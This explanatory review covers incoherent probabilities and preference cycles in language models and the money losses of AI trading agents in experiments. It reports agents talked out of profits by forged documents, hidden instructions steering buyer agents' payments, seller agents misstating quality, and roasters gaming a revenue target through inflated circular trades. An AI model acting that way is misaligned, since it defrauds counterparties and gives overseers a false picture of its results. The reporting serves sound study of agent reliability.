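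In the election example, the trader collects $1.05 and pays out $1, whoever wins. In the Donbass example, the ticket the trader bought pays whenever the ticket it sold does. If Russia ends up with between 70% and 75% of the region, the trader earns another dollar. The two India and Pakistan tickets pay in the same cases, because their questions mean the same thing.

Filbry and colleagues tested ten scenarios of each kind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 (31B) and Qwen 2.5 (32B). When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When a model answered all the questions of a scenario in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but can't carry their answers from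 one chat to the next.

The high rate across chats includes mismatches of any size, since a trader can multiply the stakes on a tiny one. A model whose answer to the same question varies by a point from run to run would therefore often fail. Some question pairs also aren't equivalent. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts will block certain restrictions on mail-in ballots and a 60% chance that courts will strike them down. The researchers count this as a Dutch book, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a coherent forecaster could give the same two answers. A trader who bought the 60-cent ticket and sold the 70-cent one would lose 90 cents if the courts only blocked the rule.

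The researchers offered the models no bets and worked out the Dutch books from their answers.

### The largest sure profit on stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar measured how large a Dutch book is as well as whether one exists. They drew 100 stock-days (a stock paired with a date) from the second half of 2025. For each one, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, to four decimal places.

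The researchers then found the most profitable set of bets with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. It solves

profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to event i, and b_i is the amount the trader stakes on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The program finds the bets with the highest worst-case profit. It limits total stakes because a trader with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet. If the highest worst-case profit is zero, the 14 probabilities fit a single distribution, and no set of bets at those probabilities can guarantee a profit.

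One especially incoherent set of answers contained these three probabilities:

- 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0
- 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1
- 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the third probability should have been 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays a third of a unit, which is what the trader owes on the wide ticket. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps the difference of 0.0111.

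The same figure measures how far the answers are from coherent. If the model raised the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowered the wide one by 0.0111, the first two would sum to the third. In general, the program's answer is the smallest amount that makes the stated probabilities coherent when each can move by up to that amount.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. The average sure profit against it was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation between runs also explains little, because the model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs before computing the profit reduced the profit only modestly.

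Across 15 models, including recent versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A model that gives both an event and its opposite a 70% chance would produce a profit of 0.2. The detailed experiments used GPT-OSS 120B, so they concern an unusually consistent model. Andrews and Sarkar chose it because it had looked coherent in earlier tests, its weights are open, and OpenAI released it before the dates it had to forecast.

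Models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but accuracy varied much less between models than coherence did. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Linked events and irrelevant details

The profit grew when the questions had more logical connections. In one experiment, the researchers showed GPT-OSS 120B the returns of two stocks on the same day. They asked about the 14 events for each stock, then about the 16 combinations of ranges, such as both returns falling below −1. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average profit in the basic experiment.

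Part of this increase is automatic, because every additional event gives the trader another possible bet, so the largest sure profit can never fall. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events fit together. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four combinations involving the other. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the dispersed sets, each combination belonged to a different range. The linked sets produced 0.0010 more profit than the dispersed sets for two stocks, and 0.0021 more in a similar comparison between two days. The model is therefore less consistent when its separate answers have to add up exactly.

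Irrelevant details had a larger effect, and could raise the profit about tenfold. The researchers tested seven versions of a short note from the user, added to the prompt. Most made the answers significantly less coherent, including one about having drunk coffee that morning and one about a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%.

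A hunch of 70% could have this effect if it pulls every answer in the same direction. Suppose the model would have answered 40% for an event and 60% for its opposite, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way toward 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which total 104% and give a trader a sure profit of 0.02 per unit staked, roughly ten times the average for GPT-OSS 120B.

Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. Naming the company made them less coherent, and adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Step-by-step instructions for making the forecast also increased the profit.

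Asking about all 14 events in the same prompt was the most effective change and reduced the profit almost to zero. Filbry and colleagues found a similar improvement when models answered related questions in one chat. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask questions this way. They didn't offer the models any bets, and they state that nobody can trade on the forecasts they studied, so their "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial returns.

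### The same inconsistency at three different prices

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had earlier used arbitrage to check forecasts on questions from prediction websites and on questions they generated from news articles. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini on ten logical relations, asking each question separately. The table shows how often o1-mini failed the checks for six of these relations.

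| Relation | What the probabilities must satisfy | Failures, prediction websites | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A and a rewording of A are equally likely | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
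| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |

A forecast failed if a trader could have used it to make a sure profit of at least 0.01. Paleka and colleagues chose that threshold to match the profit available from a forecaster who gives one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the other a 60% chance, when only one can win.

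They computed the profit under a different trading rule from the one Andrews and Sarkar later used. Their imaginary trader deals with a logarithmic market maker, a program that changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, for each dollar that the market maker has put up. Suppose the model's prices are 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. The trader moves them to 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the trader earns

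log(0.4495 ÷ 0.50) + log(0.4495 ÷ 0.40) = −0.106 + 0.117 = 0.010.

If it does not happen, the corresponding sum is also 0.010, so the sure profit is about one cent.

Under Andrews and Sarkar's rule, the price does not move, and the trader can stake one unit in total. The trader sells the model half a ticket on each of the two events, collects 55 cents, and pays out 50 cents, for a profit of five cents. With fixed prices and no limit on stakes, the profit would have no upper bound. The profit from a Dutch book therefore depends on the trading rule as well as on the model's answers.

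The logarithmic rule also gives more weight to mistakes near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite total ten points less than 100%, and answers of 50% and 60% total ten points more. But the trader earns 0.057 from the first pair, nearly six times as much as from the second.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the relation being checked. On the conditional check, the correlation between sure profit and forecasting error was 0.92 for questions from prediction websites and 0.71 for the news questions. On the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers also replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the corrected prices that the imaginary trader would set. This made the model more consistent on the relations they corrected but did not reliably improve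 its accuracy or its consistency on other relations.

The models Paleka and colleagues tested are about two years old, but Andrews and Sarkar's results show that newer ones still contradict themselves. Neither study had a trader deal with a model. Paleka and colleagues mention exploiting a decision-maker with intransitive preferences only as future work.

### Different wordings and divided questions

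A trader may be able to profit from a language model by asking it the same question in two ways. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) asked four small open models about the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Dragonevskiy read each model's probabilities from its token scores, treated these probabilities as prices, and calculated the profit from buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one.

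| Model | Average sure profit per unit staked | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A bet puts half a unit on each side, so an average profit of 0.151 means the two formats produced probabilities that differed by about 30 percentage points on average. Profits did not fall steadily with model size, and were higher against the 7-billion-parameter model than against the 3-billion-parameter one.

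These figures are exploratory. Dragonevskiy's planned main test measured the median inconsistency across several logical patterns, and all four models scored below the preset threshold of 0.05 for a meaningful effect. The large profits between formats emerged only in a later analysis. A measurement error can also look like a Dutch book. Dragonevskiy discarded the first run because the letter for one answer option shared a token with the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers.

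A text predictor might have a good reason to give different answers to the same question when the wording changes. Dragonevskiy gives a simplified example in which half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. Suppose the first author writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A perfect predictor should then give the claim a 60% chance after a formal question and a 40% chance after an informal one, because the style is evidence about who is writing. A trader who asks both ways can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents and sell it for 60. The predictor's answers are correct as predictions of text, but the style of a user's question is no evidence about whether the claim is true. More data would not remove the gap, because the training text does have this pattern.

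Dragonevskiy also built the nearest thing to an automated exploiter, a small neural network that divides a budget among eight possible bets on a model's probabilities. Four of the bets guarantee a profit if the prices are inconsistent, and the other four are decoys built on unrelated claims. The network's inputs are the prices and surface features, such as negation words, but not which bets are real. During training, the share of its budget on the real bets rose from about half to 75%. This suggests that a trader could learn where a model's inconsistencies are without checking every question by hand. The program treated the language model's probabilities as prices, so the model still made no decisions about the bets.

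Dividing a question among several models can create a Dutch book even if each model is consistent on its own. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes an agent that forecasts which kind of company will have the largest US stock market debut by an AI startup in 2026. Four specialist models each estimate the chance for one category: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. None of them has the information that the four categories cover every possibility, and their probabilities add up to 250%. A trader who sold the agent a ticket on each category at those prices would collect $2.50 and pay out $1.

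Kotawala also estimated what such inconsistencies cost on 1,770 bets with known outcomes, which a fixed rule placed in proportion to the probabilities. Using the inconsistent probabilities instead of corrected ones cost 0.115 nats (a logarithmic unit) per bet, which means ending a typical bet with about 11% less money. This is closer to a real loss than a hypothetical sure profit is, but the cost fell to 0.006 nats if the bettors themselves first applied a simple correction to the probabilities.

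### Whether the model would take the bets

The Dutch-book calculations assume that the model has to trade at the probabilities it states. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 theoretical paper about reasoning under uncertainty, makes this condition explicit. It describes a reasoner that must buy and sell at its listed prices and keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day. Once the statement has a proof, the reasoner has to pay a dollar for each share it sells, so it loses 50 cents a day for as long as the trading continues.

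A chatbot doesn't have to accept bets at the odds its answers imply. It can refuse a bet, name a different price, or ask for a better one because it doubts its own estimate. Any losses are therefore inferred from its answers. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) makes this inference when it reports that ChatGPT failed to recognize equivalent sentences "and so was subject to Dutch books".

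A model can protect itself from a Dutch book by charging a margin, buying each one-dollar ticket a little below its stated probability and selling a little above it. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that such prices are safe exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits between the buying and selling prices. If the margin is the same on every ticket, the smallest one that works is therefore the arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar compute. A margin of a quarter of a cent would cover the average for GPT-OSS 120B, but Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 20 cents.

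Ordinary trading costs would wipe out small guaranteed profits but not large ones. The risk of exploitation is most realistic when software turns a model's probabilities directly into prices at which anyone can trade, because the model then cannot refuse a trade.

### What Dutch books reveal about preferences

Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, treats Dutch books and money pumps as the same type of argument for different rules of rationality. Dutch books test beliefs and support the standard axioms of probability, while money pumps test preferences and support transitivity.

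An agent can be vulnerable to a money pump but not a Dutch book, or the reverse. Someone might have perfectly coherent beliefs about the weather but prefer Paris to Rome, Rome to Vienna, and Vienna to Paris. A trader could profit by repeatedly charging them to swap one holiday for another, but could not build a Dutch book from their forecasts. Someone else might always prefer more money to less, so that their preferences between amounts of money contain no cycle, yet give a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. They would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if it doesn't, and always get back $1.

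Dutch books and preference cycles are connected if the agent also compares bundles of tickets with cash. The person with the inconsistent forecasts values the two tickets at $1.10, so they would rather have both tickets than $1.05. They would also rather have $1.05 than $1. But the two tickets together pay $1, so these preferences form a cycle. The cycle exists only if the person adds up the values of the tickets without noticing what they pay together. Someone who notices can refuse the trade, just as someone who considers all the offers in a money pump together can avoid it.

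Incoherent probabilities are weak evidence of cycles in a model's preferences. The probabilities 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 in the stock example are incoherent, but they rank the three events without a cycle. A model can therefore be transitive on nearly every question and still give probabilities that a trader could bet against.

The price tests for flights, apartments and hotels are more closely related, since they also compare numbers that should add up. GPT-OSS 120B had the most coherent forecasts of the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, but its answers to the two kinds of price question Ford and colleagues asked often disagreed. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that coherence in one area does not guarantee it in another.

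A model's choices may also fail to follow from its beliefs and preferences, even when the beliefs are coherent and the preferences are transitive. A model might give a 90% chance of rain, prefer staying dry to traveling light, and still advise leaving the umbrella at home. Andrews describes a test, based on a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, of whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a series of investment choices. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) examines a similar question in medical diagnosis by comparing the probabilities that models report with the actions they choose. If the two do not match, a trader who builds a Dutch book from the reported probabilities may find that the model does not bet according to them.

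The finding most likely to carry over to preferences is that models contradict themselves less when related questions appear together. If the same holds for choices, a model should be less likely to produce a cycle when all the items in a money pump appear in one prompt than when it compares them in separate sessions. None of the Dutch-book experiments tested this.

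## Losses of agents that buy and sell

Since 2025, companies and researchers have let language models run shops, trade their users' belongings and buy meals in simulated markets. Many of these agents lost money, sometimes to people trying to take it. The reported losses have many causes, but none is a money pump.

A money pump would appear in an agent's accounts as a series of paid swaps that ends with the item the agent started with. By contrast, an agent that overpays for a hotel room or gives away its stock loses money in a single step.

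### Giving way to persuasion

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, in a chat channel. It was told to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes, cutting prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many metal cubes and then priced them below cost.

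One episode resembles a preference cycle. An employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, then went back to offering them within days. Nobody charged it for either change.

An agent whose ranking is consistent at each moment could still lose money in a loop if the ranking changes with the latest argument. A trader could convince the agent that B is better than A, swap B for the agent's A plus a fee, then argue the opposite and swap back for another fee.

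The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic showed the agent what each item had cost, prompted it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its manager. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. With the manager in place, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems.

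Outsiders did more damage. Joanna Stern reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that nearly 70 journalists could message a similar shop for three weeks. One reporter sent more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule, and all prices fell to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic then switched from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and added the manager. This worked until a reporter produced forged board minutes and everything became free again. According to Anthropic, the shop's model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

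Sonnet 4.5 held up much better against brief written claims. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents buy for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. They gave one business false credentials, invented reviews, warnings about its rivals, or hidden instructions aimed at the buyer's model. These tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5, but the hidden instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B and a small Qwen 3 model to send all their payments to the dishonest business. But a sentence in a restaurant's description puts much less pressure on an agent than days of conversation and forged documents.

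### First offers and list positions

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether buyers compare the proposals they receive. Every model favored the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 did best, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

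These rates alone do not show a loss, because taking the first of several equally good offers costs nothing. The cost depends on what arrives later. In this market, a customer's benefit is

benefit = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the items usually cost $20, so V is $40, and suitable offers arrive at $22, $20 and $17. A buyer that takes the first offer gets a benefit of $18 instead of $23. If the first restaurant lacks the parking the customer asked for, the buyer loses $22.

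In a simulated market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results agents received from 3 to 100. Customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that poorly matched businesses filled the agents' context and that the agents then accepted these businesses' early proposals, but they did not separate the two causes.

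The order of search results affected strong models less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, while the small Qwen 3 model picked the third-listed one 57.1% of the time when choosing restaurants and 66.7% when choosing contractors.

Studies of online shopping report larger position effects. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents built on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the sellers' marketing cues were weak. If two products appear equally often in each order, a 56.3% rate means that each product's share of purchases is about 13 points higher when it comes first. The study found no sign that position distorted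 agents' responses to price. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), agents were told not to be influenced by position. The instruction's effect varied by model, and the bias remained.

A money pump that depends on listing order could not run in the shopping experiments, because each trial ends after one purchase. The agent can therefore lose at most the difference in value between the product it bought and the best one on the page.

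### Weaker bargaining and missing information

An agent can also do badly simply because the other side bargains better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The run that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, all between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the three parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Haiku paid $2.45 more than Opus as a buyer and received $2.68 less as a seller. The median price was $12. One participant sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

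Another agent in that experiment bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. This was not a money pump, even though he paid for a duplicate, because he ended up with two snowboards. The agent's only information about what he owned came from an interview of less than ten minutes.

Bargaining also decided much of the profit in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee trade in which six agents ran two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. Eight models each ran one of the roasters in three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, about $15,900. It offered farmers 15% less than their asking price on average, and paid about $4 per kilogram when other models paid $5 to $7. The farmers could sell to only two roasters, so most of this advantage came out of their income. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 on average because it sold for little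 more than it paid, though its result varied by about $1,000 between runs.

Missing information was a more serious problem in markets where only the seller knows what the buyer is getting. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played customers with a problem and experts who could fix it. Half the problems were small and half were big. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. Customers received 10 minus the price if their problem was solved, and 1.6 if they stayed out of the market.

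Suppose experts X and Y must each charge the listed price of the treatment they give, and each one's listed prices average 5. Expert X charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. X makes a profit of 1 on either, so X has no reason to choose the wrong one, and the customer's average benefit is 10 − 5 = 5. Expert Y charges 4 and 6, making a profit of 2 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one, so Y does best by giving everyone the cheap one. The customer's average benefit is then 5 − 4 = 1, which is less than the customer would get by staying away.

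GPT-5.1 customers looked at how high prices were, not at the incentives those prices gave the expert. Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets under each set of rules and, under most of them, 15 markets of 16 rounds each. Fraud persisted through the repeated rounds unless the experts had instructions to care about others. A customer who keeps returning to a cheap but dishonest expert pays each time for a new service whose quality it cannot see, so its repeated losses do not show a preference cycle. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, found similar deception among GPT-4o agents that sold goods. Sellers misstated quality when only customer ratings restrained them, and did so less when they had to put up a deposit that a cheated buyer could claim.

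Sometimes the agent lacked information about its own past actions. A Gemini agent began running a café in Stockholm in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Some of the spending was on setup, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An employee of Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, explained that the agent forgot old orders once they left its context window. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

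An agent that forgot its past trades would also be open to a money pump, but the café's agent only bought too much of the same things and did not trade them back.

Poor arithmetic explains little of the losses in these accounts. In one message from *Project Vend*, the manager agent calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low, but the error cost nothing. The metal cubes sold at a loss because the agent quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost.

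Some agents lost money without anyone taking advantage of them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and made no sales. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most of 14 models failed in a simulated 500-day start-up because they lacked a steady strategy. Claude Fable 5's best run turned $1 million into $47.15 million, so the strongest models can do well when the rules are fixed.

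### How many losses came from a cycle

The table sorts the main cases by the cause that best explains each loss.

| Agent and setting | Trials | Loss | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, office shop | 1 shop, about a month | Shop lost value overall | Persuasion, prices set without checking costs |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, newsroom shop | 1 shop, 3 weeks | More than $1,000 | Persuasion, forged documents |
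| Claude Sonnet 4, simulated market | 5 runs | 65.4% of customers' benefit when search results rose from 3 to 100 | Probably first offers and poor matches |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, office marketplace | 2 runs with mixed models | $2.45 per purchase, $2.68 per sale | Weaker bargaining |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, coffee roaster | 3 runs of 90 days | $210 on average | Thin profit margins |
| GPT-5.1, expert services | 50 short or 15 long markets per condition | Payments for wrong or unnecessary treatment | Missing information |
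| Gemini, Stockholm café | 1 café, first month | Spending about $10,000 above sales | Setup costs, forgotten orders |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, new businesses | 5 businesses, 77 hours | $89 per business | No sales |

None of the eight losses came from a preference cycle. The table omits position effects because the shopping studies measured how often position changed a choice, not how much money buyers lost.

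### A circular trade that is not a money pump

In a separate CoffeeBench experiment, agents did trade goods in a loop. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, and that no other measure counted. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed a swap to its rival. When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two traded coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue. Payment was due in 90 days, after the run ended.

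The researchers also tested a net income target of $8,000, with and without a rule that marks down overpriced stock at the end of the run. The table shows how many of three runs contained an inflated circular trade.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net income, no markdown | Net income, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
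| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A money pump leaves its victim worse off by the victim's own preferences. The two roasters ended up with as much coffee as before and more revenue, the only goal in their instructions. Preferring more revenue to less is transitive, and each agent knew the whole plan in advance. The board, rather than the agents, has reason to complain, because it presumably wanted revenue as a sign of real business.

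A small change to the prices would make the swap look like a money pump. Suppose a roaster with a revenue target sells 30 kilograms of coffee for $30,000 and buys the same amount back for $31,500. It has met its target and has its coffee back, but it owes $1,500 more than it will receive. A rival who knew the target could repeat this trade until the roaster ran out of money, even though the roaster's preferences contain no cycle. To show that an agent has cyclic preferences, researchers therefore need to know what it was trying to achieve, as well as that it lost money by selling goods and buying them back.

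Trading loops can do damage even when they serve a target. Under the net-income target, two copies of GPT-6 Astra sold each other one kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, though it had cost about $7. One of them then turned down both retailers' orders for roasted coffee, because roasting would have used up the expensive kilogram first. A one-sentence ban on fraud or a warning about an audit stopped the inflated trades, but the agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost.

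### Whether cycles matter if nobody sees one

Most of these experiments could not have revealed a money pump, so the absence of money pumps in them is not good evidence that preference cycles are harmless. Buyers in Magentic Marketplace can pay for a meal but cannot sell it back, and Bansal and colleagues leave resale for future work. Shopping tests stop after one purchase. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year of running a vending machine, with dishonest suppliers and refund demands, but the score is the final bank balance, so a loss to a preference cycle would appear only as a lower score.

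CoffeeBench comes closest to a fair test because any firm can trade any good with any other. In the main experiment, no model traded with its rival roaster. In the experiment with targets, the researchers counted a circular trade as inflated only if a price was more than 1.5 times the most that consumers would pay, so a money pump that charged a few cents per kilogram would not have counted. The researchers have published the full records, so someone could search them for goods that returned to a firm at a loss.

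The opponents also did not know the agents' preferences, and none surveyed them before trading. Suppose an agent holds one of 50 items and receives offers of the other 49 at random. Even if a quarter of all triples were cycles, which is close to the maximum, three successive offers would take the agent around a cycle only about once in 400 tries. A trader who had already found a cycle would need three offers. The opponents' failure to pump the agents therefore shows very little about what an informed trader could do.

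Most of the agents also had a goal that makes preference cycles unlikely. An agent that runs a shop for profit can rank every outcome by the money it brings in. Cycles are more likely when an agent must weigh different qualities against each other, as when it chooses a holiday for someone. Of these experiments, Project Deal is closest to that situation, but Anthropic did not try to make its marketplace adversarial.

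The results do support the narrower conclusion that people who set out to take money from these agents found quicker methods than a money pump. They had no need to look for a preference cycle when a forged document could make everything free. The easiest method may change as developers block the obvious ones. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's employees tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price.

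## Making a model's preferences more consistent

The simplest remedies for inconsistency need no new training. A reasoning mode made some models more consistent, and putting all the related questions in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence from GPT-OSS 120B's forecasts. When questions are asked separately, developers can ask the model to revise its preferences, train it to be consistent, or correct its answers with other software. Most of the evidence on training and correction is about stated probabilities, not preferences.

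### Asking the model to remove its cycles

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* tried the direct approach in 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The models chose between cards from Dominion, a game in which cards give players different resources. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and used six prompts. Six cards form 15 pairs and 20 triples, and choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in five of the 20 triples on average.

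GPT-4 produced far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers asked the models whether to change their preferences to remove a cycle, GPT-4 chose to do so 100% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept some of its cycles.

GPT-4's answers suggest that it treated a cycle as a fault once someone pointed it out, but they do not show that it would notice one during a series of trades. A new session would also start with the old preferences unless software stored the revised ones.

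The model also has to decide which choice to reverse. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, reversing one choice can produce the ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Which choice it reverses matters to the study's researchers, who worry about AI systems that would disable their own alignment mechanisms if they could. Suppose a model puts honesty above finishing a task, finishing a task above the user's comfort, and the user's comfort above honesty. Reversing the first preference would give it a consistent ranking with the task first, then comfort, and honesty last.

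### Penalizing inconsistency during training

Standard training scores each answer separately, so it never registers that two answers conflict. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should also score groups of related answers. In the simplest version, training minimizes

task error + λ × inconsistency,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The task error has to stay in the formula because a model can be consistent in useless ways, for instance by giving the same answer to everything. Consistency training can also backfire. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which it made test models more likely to agree with whatever the user believed.

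Developers can also clean the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ELSPR* for models that judge text. They drew each set of pairwise verdicts as a graph, with an arrow for every verdict, removed the verdicts that created cycles, and trained a judge on the rest. Before any cleaning, they measured non-transitivity of 67.96% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max. Since random verdicts produce cycles in only 25% of triples, this figure is probably the share of whole sets of answers that contain at least one cycle. Filtering removes contradictory examples, but it cannot identify which verdict in a cycle was the mistake.

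Andrews proposes penalties that need no labeled answers. Software generates choice problems, the model answers them, and the software computes how far the answers are from fitting the axioms.

| What the model does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| States probabilities for related events | Largest sure profit per unit staked |
| Divides budgets between goods | 1 − CCEI |
| Buys tickets that pay out in different circumstances | 1 − E |

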